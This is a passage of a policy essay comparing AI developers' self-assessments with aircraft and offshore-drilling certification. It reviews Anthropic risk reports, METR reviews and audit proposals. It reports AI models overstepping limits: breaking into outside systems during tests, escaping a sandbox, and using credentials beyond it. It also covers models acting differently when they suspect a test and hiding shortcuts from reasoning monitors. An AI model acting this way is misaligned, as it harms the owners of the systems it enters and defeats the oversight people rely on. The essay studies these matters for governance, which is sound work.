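Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on the grounds that regulation had to "keep pace with the technology itself". If a legislature wrote today's best test for bioweapons risk into a statute, the test might be useless within a year. A developer can revise its framework much faster than a legislature can amend a statute. Anthropic made a related argument for SB 53 in a letter of support that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduces. It preferred disclosure to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the earlier bill, and said that SB 53 would formalise what it and several competitors already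 did. It added that without a law, competition could push developers to cut back their safety programmes.

Supporters of this approach also argue that the science is immature. No agreed method exists for measuring how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe, so an official who set a numerical limit would be guessing. The Governor's expert group noted that developers have the fullest information about their models. But it said that developers alone could not fully understand the technology's risks, and it recommended outside assessment as well.

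People who commented on the expert group's draft said that AI auditing lacked standards and that evaluators had trouble getting access to models. In a letter on another California bill, the Business Software Alliance said there were no solid rules for auditors' professional conduct. An audit by someone unqualified could be worse than no audit if it reassured people without good reason.

These are good arguments against putting detailed technical limits into law, but weaker ones for letting a developer decide whether it has kept its own promises. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests in its framework, or released a model after crossing a threshold that was supposed to prevent the release, without a settled science of catastrophic risk. The July version of SB 53 required little more than these checks.

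The shortage of auditors is also partly the result of policy. A law can require developers to give auditors access to their models, and it can assign someone to write standards. In 2026 California legislators considered SB 813, a bill on AI auditors. According to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, one version would have created a state commission on AI safety and had a state agency publish safety standards. Amendments on 24 August removed the commission and the state standards. The Business Software Alliance welcomed the change, arguing that companies could rely on impact assessments and risk management programmes without the problems that third-party audits cause.

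The trade group may reasonably think that a state should not set technical standards. But until someone else sets them, their absence remains a reason not to require audits. The MMS put off its cementing requirements in 2003 for a similar reason.

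## The record of AI developers' self-assessments

AI developers began publishing assessments of their own models before any law required them to. Much of this record concerns Anthropic, which has published long risk reports and let outsiders review several of them.

### How a developer reaches its conclusion

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, lists the capabilities that would call for stronger precautions. Under the policy, the company periodically publishes a risk report.

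The process starts with tests. Some measure whether a model can, for example, help make a biological weapon or do the work of Anthropic's own researchers. Others check for misalignment, meaning that a model acts in ways its developer would reject, such as by deceiving people or sabotaging a task. Anthropic also reviews a model before its own staff start using it. When the company releases a model, it publishes a system card with the test results. A risk report also covers unreleased models.

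*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was a trial of the format. Four people wrote it, two others reviewed it internally, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed it externally.

The current example is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. It deals with misalignment, automated AI research, and biological and chemical weapons. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, sets out how the misalignment argument works. Anthropic divides misalignment into three kinds: the kind it already knows about, a hidden kind that would affect most of what a model does, and a hidden kind that would appear only in particular circumstances. For each kind it considers the probability that the problem exists (*p*), the harm expected if it does (*h*), and the fraction of that harm that safeguards would fail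 to prevent (*u*). The total is then

risk = *p*₁*h*₁*u*₁ + *p*₂*h*₂*u*₂ + *p*₃*h*₃*u*₃

Anthropic defended its estimates with eight claims. The first was that its models are bad at doing things covertly, because they struggle to reason or act without leaving traces. Together, the claims implied that the risk was very low, but Anthropic rated it "low", one step higher, to allow for uncertainty.

The formula is sound, but *u* is easy to underestimate. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of a hidden problem, and monitoring normally misses 1 percent of the harm from bad behaviour. The product is one in ten thousand. But a model that could hide a problem from its testers might also hide it from the monitors, which would raise *u* to nearly 100 percent and the product to nearly one in a hundred. Anthropic concedes that if its first claim is false, many of the others fail too.

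Anthropic's policy has traditionally left the decision to release a model to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy, rather than to the people who run the tests. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company, may request an outside review of a risk report. Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so for this report. The report includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, which raised some of the same concerns as human critics.

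### What METR concluded

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's misalignment argument. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or to the training meant to make the models behave. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

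METR's reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto its publication, but did neither. After hearing Anthropic's comments, METR made only minor changes and did not alter its conclusions.

Yet even this limited access changed METR's view on one important point, the strength of Anthropic's monitoring. The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and they led METR to think that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The reviewers reached this view by reading a fuller copy of the same document, without testing a model or inspecting a computer system.

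In May, METR (2026) had found a similar gap between conclusion and evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the evidence in the original report alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research.

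Anthropic's conclusion was probably correct both times. But a company can be right that the risk is low because its models are still too weak to do much damage, and that conclusion will stay correct only until the models become more capable. METR's agreement is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic's method would detect a serious risk in time.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low. However, it thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

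The reviews also came late. The August report described Anthropic's models as of 15 July, and METR published its reviews 97 and 113 days later, on 20 October and 5 November. By then the reviews could improve the next report but not change how Anthropic had already used those models.

### How much outsiders can see

Anthropic has since given METR much better access. A METR team now has access similar to an employee's, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Dmytro Sizov reports in the Ukrainian article *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look "Under the Hood"* (2026) that the team's six members use company laptops, offices and internal tools. Anthropic encourages its staff to speak to the team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment.

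Anthropic gave up its right to veto what this team publishes. It can still demand redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

Redactions can still leave readers with little evidence to judge. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive non-public data but could redact any of it from the published text. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. This concern is reasonable, because a detailed account of how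 AI accelerates research might help others do the same. But the redactions mean that the public has to trust METR instead of Anthropic, and METR said that much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that this trust would be misplaced, because METR has too few staff and too many personal connections to the people it examines, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

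METR's reviews are some evidence against the charge that it is too friendly, because it criticised Anthropic's reasoning when Anthropic could have vetoed the result. The objection that METR lacks authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic invited METR in, can ask it to leave, and doesn't have to act on its findings. Boeing's ARs were much closer to their employer than METR's staff are to Anthropic, but an AR could refuse to make a finding that Boeing needed.

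Few other developers allow as much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. It covered one month and examined only whether AI agents used inside the companies might act against them. METR also investigated how OpenAI's agents came to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic also uses SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

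Outside evaluators can have limited access to a model before its release. In June, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5 with 38 of its hardest software tasks and a small amount of extra information from Anthropic. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested had solved before, and METR could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities from the tests alone. METR judged that the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said it would need more time, tests and information from Anthropic to give a more confident answer.

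### Incidents that developers missed

Real incidents can also help check a self-assessment, because they show what a model did when nobody had planned a test of its behaviour. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems three times during cybersecurity tests designed by an outside partner. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

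Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model wrote and did. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff found them in August while collecting material to give to METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. Preparing for an outside review therefore exposed a mistake before the reviewers had looked at anything.

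The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is reassuring about the scale of the problem, although a model prone to excusing such behaviour may not judge it reliably.

Mowshowitz sees a problem for the risk report, in which Anthropic argues that it would probably notice if its models were seriously misbehaving. Anthropic did not notice these intrusions until it looked for them, after similar events at OpenAI. The intrusions happened during tests, which Anthropic may monitor differently from everyday use, so they do not refute the argument, but they make it harder to accept on Anthropic's word.

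The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, got a worse result in its own tests. It asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately enabled and the usual safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs (21 percent), in ways that affected real people and organisations. The rate applies only to these unusual conditions, and customers would normally have used the model with safeguards on. But a government tester observed the behaviour itself, and Anthropic could not control whether it became public.

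Anthropic has explained its incidents inconsistently. In a letter to Congress, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), it wrote that they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from the letter. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security, but also to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, agreed that the company could have handled the letter better.

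### Changing the framework

A developer can also avoid breaking its framework by changing it. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard it would soon have to meet for Claude Opus 4, so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later Anthropic announced that the model had triggered the standard. It disclosed the change in its record of revisions, but because of the timing, it never had to meet the stricter version.

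Anthropic made a larger change to its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to slow down or stop if it could not make its models acceptably safe. The third version dropped the commitment to do so unilaterally. In October, Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, criticized both this change and Anthropic's decision to write a separate "frontier compliance framework". He called the framework weaker and said it contained nothing binding about the use of models inside the company.

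Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. He also listed things the company had done for safety to its own disadvantage, such as supporting SB 53 and delaying the release of a model. The flexibility argument has some merit, because a promise written years earlier may require something useless. But SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its published framework. If the compliance framework is the legally binding one, Anthropic can make more ambitious promises elsewhere without legal consequences for breaking them.

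Anthropic also reworded two thresholds in its August 2026 risk report. The threshold for novel biological weapons now considers only whether a model could substitute for scarce human experts, not other ways it might help. The other change was to the threshold for automated AI research, and METR later thought that models covered by the report might have crossed an early warning threshold. This doesn't show that Anthropic reworded anything to avoid a consequence, and Mowshowitz thought the new wording on research was harder to follow but acceptable. Mowshowitz expects developers to change a threshold if a model crosses it harmlessly, and to act on an obvious danger even if no model has technically crossed a threshold. If so, the framework adds no restraint beyond the judgement of a developer's own managers.

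Disputes about whether a developer has broken its framework often concern the framework's wording. In February 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity capability as "high", and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment that were not in place. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied with the law. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. California's deleted audit clause would have covered this kind of unclear wording.

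Some complaints have been about when developers publish their assessments. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, describing the release as experimental, and published its model card, a short equivalent of a system card, about three weeks later. People could therefore use the model before they could read its safety results. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking an international commitment on transparency. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments.

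### Unwelcome disclosures

Developers have also disclosed facts in their self-assessments that they had reason to hide. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic said that it had let its grading process see and influence models' written reasoning a good deal, had directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and had given unmonitored, unrestricted agents access to sensitive resources. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of such reports, concluded that Anthropic had revealed a lot that it did not have to, some of it alarming.

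Google made a comparable disclosure in October 2026, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model then openly discussed shortcuts 61 percent less often, but the share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Someone monitoring only the written reasoning would have seen a great improvement while the model was becoming harder to monitor.

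Google's disclosure is better evidence of candour than Anthropic's account of the intrusions. Anthropic had to notify the organisations whose systems its models had entered, so the intrusions might have become public anyway. Google's error happened inside the company and affected no outsider. However, the disclosure also helped Google, which used the example to support its policy of not penalising what models write in their reasoning.

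Employees sometimes reveal what official reports do not. In November 2026, Axios reported that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back.

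Neither response denied the doubts. But "many" employees is vague, and a news report, unlike Boeing's survey of its ARs, cannot show what share of the staff agreed. The Axios report is consistent with Anthropic's August assessment, which covered models from July, but it suggests that an assessment can become outdated within months.

### What the record leaves out

A company that publishes nothing about its mistakes can look better than one that publishes a great deal. Anthropic appears so often here partly because it wrote long reports and let METR criticise them. That does not show that its models or staff are worse than those of a developer that has published no such reports. An unfavourable disclosure is more informative than a favourable one, because a company has little reason to invent an embarrassing training error. If a report mentions no errors, there may have been none, or the company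 may have left them out.

Developers also choose which dangers to assess. In its August report, Anthropic did not treat cyberattacks as a main threat, although the intrusions it disclosed that summer were all cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz understood the reasoning that such attacks were not catastrophic enough on their own, but thought Anthropic needed to deal with them anyway.

Ajeya Cotra, who took part in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' claims about losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify or disprove. For instance, nobody has agreed on what evidence would disprove the claim that "the risk is low".

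### Models that suspect a test

Even a candid developer may get the wrong answer if a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. This was METR's main disagreement with Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 (METR 2026). In its August report, Anthropic lists the problem as a limitation but argues that it only partly undermines the tests. Mowshowitz thinks it could undermine them considerably, especially if a model is dangerously misaligned, because such a model would have the most to gain from behaving well under observation.

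*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reports that Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, against 39 percent for Mythos 5. But it also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in the real world harder to predict. The improvement may therefore be partly real and partly a result of the model behaving better when it suspects a test.

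Outside evaluators have the same problem. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96 percent of cases. Under the rule of three used earlier for aircraft accidents, an assessor would need about 300 tests without any misbehaviour to show, with 95 percent confidence, that an unsuspecting model misbehaves less than 1 percent of the time. If the model is unsuspecting in only 4 percent of tests, the assessor would need about 7,500 tests (300 ÷ 0.04).

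That may be too pessimistic, because suspicion of a test does not always change a model's behavior. It may also be too optimistic, because assessors usually learn of the suspicion from the model's written reasoning, and Google's training error showed that a model can stop mentioning something while continuing to do it.

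## Whether the two cases carry over to AI developers

Several writers on AI governance treat the 737 MAX as a warning against letting developers assess themselves. The closest parallel is in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026), which describes self-certification as a central cause of the crashes and as the default way of governing advanced AI today. Strictly, Boeing's arrangement was delegated certification, so calling both cases self-certification obscures a difference between them.

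The argument from Boeing and Deepwater Horizon to AI has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The people who assessed safety depended on a company that was under schedule pressure.
2. The agency overseeing them lacked staff and information.
3. Serious facts stayed inside the company.
4. AI developers' evaluators, and whoever oversees them, are in the same position.
5. So developers' assessments of their own models deserve little reliance.

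### Testing the premises

Boeing's ARs were paid by a company that stood to lose hundreds of millions of dollars if the MAX required simulator training, and many of them said in Boeing's own survey that they perceived potential pressure. But the officials who approved BP's permits did not work for BP, so premise 1 fails for Deepwater Horizon. Both regulators were short of staff. Boeing kept serious facts from the FAA, whereas BP told the MMS most of what it planned to do. Deepwater Horizon is therefore mainly evidence about overstretched officials, and only the Boeing case supports the full argument.

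Barkett and colleagues add two older disasters, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The night before Challenger's launch, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol argued that freezing weather could make the seals in the booster rockets fail. They lost the argument, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off. Engineers had recorded damage to the seals on earlier flights, but each safe return made the next launch easier to approve. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which people come to accept a departure from safe practice because nothing has gone wrong yet.

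The four premises leave out another danger. A developer that has released several models without a catastrophe may take that record as evidence that the next model is safe, even though it is more capable.

Barkett and colleagues chose their cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they concede that the cases do not show how often such conditions lead to disaster.

Premise 4 is partly true. Developers compete to release models first, and Barkett and colleagues cite three former OpenAI employees, Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and William Saunders, among those who have spoken publicly about safety at the company. But people who resign over safety are not a representative sample of those who stay, whereas Boeing's survey, despite its faults, reached more than 520 people who were still doing the job. Oversight of AI developers is weaker than oversight of Boeing was, at least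 in California, where no official has to check an assessment. The record on whether developers disclose serious facts is mixed. Anthropic and Google have both published embarrassing findings, but METR thought Anthropic's monitoring looked weaker after reading the unpublished version of a report.

Suppose all four premises are true. How much reliance is "little"? That depends on how often a developer would declare a dangerous model safe. Imagine that one new model in 20 has a dangerous flaw. The developer declares 98 percent of sound models safe, but also 80 percent of flawed ones, because it misses the flaw or explains it away. Among the models it declares safe, the share with a flaw is then

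(0.05 × 0.80) ÷ (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.98) ≈ 4.1 percent

The declaration has barely reduced the risk from its initial 5 percent. If an independent assessor passed only 20 percent of flawed models, the share of approved models that are flawed would fall to about 1.1 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show that the argument depends on how many flawed models the assessor passes. Schedule pressure, weak oversight and secrecy are reasons to expect a company to pass a large share of its flawed products, but investigations of disasters cannot establish how large that share is.

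A company's own declaration can have value. In the European Union, manufacturers of many ordinary products declare that they comply with the law. Brundage and colleagues point out that these manufacturers must test against agreed standards, keep detailed technical records and accept legal responsibility if the product turns out to be unsafe. Regulators spot-check products and can order recalls, and riskier products need approval from an accredited outside body. This suggests that self-assessment deserves little reliance where nobody outside the company has set a standard or is likely to check, which is a narrower conclusion than the one in the list.

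### Where AI developers' position is weaker

Boeing's authorized representatives (ARs) had a legal duty to apply federal rules, and they could refuse to make a finding that the company needed. An AI developer's evaluator who objects has no comparable power to delay a release.

Boeing also knew its product better than AI developers know theirs. Barkett and colleagues note that Boeing had five decades of experience with the 737, while the leading AI developers are not much more than a decade old and build systems that are harder to inspect.

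An AI model can also cause harm before its release. An airliner on a test flight endangers its crew and perhaps people on the ground, but it carries no passengers until the regulator approves it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was still evaluating escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Even a strict rule against releasing a model without approval would not have prevented this.

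### Where the comparison breaks down

The FAA can compare an aircraft with a regulation, but AI has no settled test of safety, and the way trained models work makes it difficult to borrow aviation's. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) explains that for the most critical aircraft software, every requirement must be traceable to code and a test, and all code must be traceable to a requirement. Certifiers treat code that no requirement explains as a fault, even if it works.

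Nobody can trace a trained model's behaviour back to requirements in this way, because it comes from data and training, and the same prompt may produce different answers. Zietsman is promoting a separate framework for AI policy documents, but European aviation authorities have acknowledged the same problem with certifying machine learning.

So moving evaluators from a developer to a government agency would not give them anything like an airworthiness rule to apply. This is a serious limit on the analogy, though it is easy to exaggerate. Traceable software did not prevent the MAX crashes, because MCAS did largely what its designers had specified and the specification was at fault. The inquiries faulted Boeing and the FAA for failing to share test results and question assumptions, and reviewers can do both without a settled test of safety.

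Models also change quickly. A type certificate covers one design, and the FAA must approve significant changes. An AI developer can give a model new tools, relax a filter or change its instructions without training a new model. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit may become misleading within days or weeks. They want each conclusion to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. A single approval like the MAX's would offer much less assurance for a model.

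Few outsiders have the expertise to judge the most advanced AI systems. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of them. Barkett and colleagues argue that the shortage gets worse each year, because people learn to evaluate these models by building them.

Limited access may be a bigger problem than headcount. Outside testers generally see only what a developer chooses to show them, while the FAA may inspect Boeing's records at any time. The UK AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff, several times the 24 engineers in the FAA office that oversaw Boeing. Brundage and colleagues say that, even so, British and American government testers have found problems in models before release, which the developers then fixed.

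In their favour, AI developers employ large safety teams and discuss their own possible failures in public, far more than Boeing or NASA did before their disasters. Barkett and colleagues accept this, but doubt that awareness is enough while commercial pressure remains.

They also suggest a test of whether developers are learning or drifting. Developers who are learning would revise their safety frameworks in response to new safety findings, while those who are drifting would revise them after competitors' moves and make the rules more permissive. Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause unilaterally looks permissive, but one company's revisions can't settle the question. A rival's powerful new model is also both a competitive threat and new information about risk, so a revision that follows it could be evidence for either explanation.

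### Licensed private regulators

Clark and Hadfield conclude from the MAX that companies should not regulate themselves, even on a government's behalf, but they also doubt that governments alone can keep up with AI. They propose a market in regulation. A government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses several private firms to achieve it. Every company in the industry must hire one of these firms but can switch to another. The firm writes the detailed rules, monitors the company and can fine it. The government checks the results and can suspend or revoke the firm's licence.

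Private regulators would therefore compete on price and efficiency but not, in theory, on leniency. As an aviation example, Clark and Hadfield imagine that a manufacturer like Boeing had turned its safety staff into an independent start-up. The FAA might have required the start-up to guarantee that typical pilots could learn to use a new aircraft within a day. The start-up would then have had a strong reason to test how ordinary pilots handled MCAS. Its engineers would not have taken orders from managers who wanted the MAX certified quickly, although the start-up would still have wanted Boeing's business.

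Clark and Hadfield illustrate this danger with the history of credit-rating agencies. Investors originally paid the agencies to rate bonds. In the 1970s the agencies began to charge the bonds' issuers instead, while American regulators increasingly required banks and other institutions to rely on the ratings. The regulators barely supervised the agencies and shielded them from lawsuits. In the 2008 financial crisis, whole classes of securities with the highest rating turned out to be junk. Clark and Hadfield also cite a study which found that Standard & Poor's, after errors damaged its reputation, recovered by issuing more optimistic ratings than its competitors.

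Clark and Hadfield are more hopeful about medical devices. Under a programme that became fully operational in 2017, a manufacturer can hire one private auditor whose report Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States all accept. Government officials watch some of the audits. Participation rose from 222 manufacturers in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018. This growth shows that manufacturers find the programme convenient, but not that devices became safer. Clark and Hadfield thought it was too early to judge.

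Clark and Hadfield's proposal is hardest to apply to the AI risks that worry people most. A government can count car accidents and see which private regulator's clients have too many, but a regulator that is lax about catastrophic risks could have a perfect record for years because no catastrophe has happened yet. The market might also be too small. Clark and Hadfield say that two or three developers could not support several competing regulators, and if only one or two regulators dominate, a government may not dare to revoke a licence.

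Governments would still need to understand the technology. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), a later version of the proposal, Hadfield and Clark accept that overseeing private regulators requires robust funding and more technical expertise inside government. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models such a market mathematically, assumes a government strong enough to make every developer use a regulator. The FAA had that kind of power over Boeing but lacked the staff and information to use it well.

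### Audits at four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues reject Boeing's arrangement more completely than Clark and Hadfield do. They regard certification by the company's own people as a conflict of interest, and want independent auditors with access to confidential information to examine AI developers.

Auditors would study a whole company instead of one model, because an audit of the best-known model could miss a riskier one that only employees use. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels that indicate how much an auditor has verified.

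| Level | Duration | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | The model's responses, and some internal information about it | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2: moderate | At least several months | Samples of test logs, safety documents and records of decisions; staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment |
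| 3: high | Several years | Any model, process or decision, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Everything, with tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has yet thought of |

At level 1, auditors mostly believe what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic sabotage report among the first audits of this kind. At level 2, auditors repeat some of the company's tests and ask staff how decisions really get made. At level 3, they can look into anything, and someone other than the company must pay them. Level 4 draws on the verification of arms-control treaties, where inspectors must assume the other side may cheat.

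The MAX case shows why the level matters. A level 1 auditor who relied on Boeing's summaries would probably have misunderstood MCAS, as the FAA did. A level 2 auditor might have found the ten-second simulator test if the sample had included the right coordination sheet. A level 3 auditor could have demanded all the sheets, but would still have had to recognise which ones mattered.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all developers of the most advanced AI, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they did not consider levels 3 and 4 feasible, but thought both might become so during 2027 if investment began soon. They estimate that level 1 would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000, level 2 $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. A company with annualized revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.01 percent of it on a $5 million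 audit. Cost is therefore a poor reason not to audit the largest developers, though it could deter a small one.

A better objection is that auditors depend on their clients for income. Enron, an energy company that collapsed after an accounting scandal, had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Other professions often doubt an auditor's independence if one client provides more than 10 or 15 percent of its fees. An auditor whose clients all pay equal fees needs at least seven of them to stay below 15 percent, and 11 to stay below 10 percent. There may not be that many leading AI developers, and they would not all choose the same auditor.

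An auditor that takes no money from developers can still depend on them for access to the next model. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, a fund run by a regulator or a levy on the industry could pay for audits. They do not recommend any one of these, because there is little evidence on how well they work. The Gujarat experiment supports a common fund only as one of several changes made together, which would be hard to arrange with so few qualified auditors.

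Auditors also lack agreed criteria. If a developer promises only that it "considered safety", an auditor can truthfully confirm that it did so without telling the public anything useful. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to apply good industry practice as well as the company's own policies, and they propose a body that would inspect auditors and could revoke their accreditation. That body could not stop a developer from ignoring a careful auditor. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that assess AI models, so they have a professional interest in more auditing.

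### Better-supervised delegation

People disagree about whether delegation was the mistake. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, the Transportation Secretary's special committee and Congress all accepted delegation in some form. Defenders make the good practical argument that an outside auditor who visits for three weeks will never know a design as well as the people who made it.

The U.S. Code now protects ARs' right to contact the FAA and requires the agency to assign advisers to the ARs at makers of large airliners. The advisers must talk to ARs regularly and monitor their work, so an AR no longer has to initiate contact. The FAA must also audit each ODA unit at least once every seven years.

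An equivalent for AI would be a group of evaluators who work inside a developer but whom a government agency approves and supervises. They could see test results as soon as their colleagues did and follow a model through every change, so they would keep up with the speed of AI development better than occasional audits would.

However, an AI version of the ODA would need an agency with the power to approve models and a set of requirements for evaluators to apply, and the United States has neither. Without requirements, evaluators would be like the ARs who learned that MCAS could activate repeatedly, accepted that this broke no rule and had nothing to report. The evaluators' employer would also still decide their pay. A seven-year audit cycle makes little sense for AI, since Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4 to Mythos 5.2 in about 18 months.

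Anthropic's arrangement with METR is somewhere between delegation and auditing, because METR's team works inside the company but has no public authority.

### Matching safeguards to failures

These proposals share several safeguards. The table matches five of them to failures in the Boeing and Deepwater Horizon cases.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator keeps decisions about new or dangerous features | The FAA delegated the safety documents related to MCAS | Mixed. Experts thought FAA involvement would have improved MCAS, but the FAA made the mistaken decision on pilot training itself |
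| Assessors have a direct line to the regulator | ARs took difficulties to Boeing's own unit first | Weak. Reviewers in 2024 saw fewer opportunities for interference, but nobody measured whether findings changed |
| The company must disclose adverse results | The FAA did not learn of the ten-second simulator test | Indirect. The case shows the need, but theory suggests that low penalties will not secure compliance |
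| The company does not control assessors' pay | Boeing managers influenced ARs' salaries | The strongest, from a randomised trial in Gujarat, but for pollution audits and as part of a package |
| The regulator has enough expert staff | One MMS engineer reviewed several hundred permits a year | Consistent across investigations and audits, but no controlled comparison |

None of these safeguards works well alone. For example, the U.S. Code now requires the FAA to independently review any manufacturer's proposal for how much training pilots need on a new airliner. That review will help only if the manufacturer also discloses how the aircraft behaves.

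Disclosure also works only if someone competent reads what is disclosed, as the MMS's unenforced rule on blowout preventers showed. An AI developer could meet a disclosure duty by sending a regulator thousands of pages of test results without anyone noticing a worrying result among them. A better rule would require the developer to identify results that contradict its safety case and explain why it still considers the model safe.

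Expert staff also need a sensible way to choose what to check. Clark and Hadfield cite a 2011 report by the Transportation Department's inspector general, based on FAA audits from 2005 to 2008. The inspector general found 45 instances in which the FAA had missed failures in the certification of safety systems. In one, there was no evidence that critical tests of an engine component had taken place. An AI regulator could begin by checking for evidence that critical tests were done.

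The evidence for a direct line is weaker than its popularity suggests. Barkett and colleagues propose a stronger version for developers, in which employees would submit written safety objections, managers would have to answer in writing, and someone outside the chain of command would review the dispute. The Boeing records support part of this idea. The AR who worried about repeated activation told colleagues, but the concern went no further than them. A formal objection would have been harder to drop, though no comparison shows how often such a procedure changes a decision.

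Making pay independent of the company would be much harder for a developer's own evaluators than for outside auditors, because employees may hold company shares and hope for promotion.

### One test result under three arrangements

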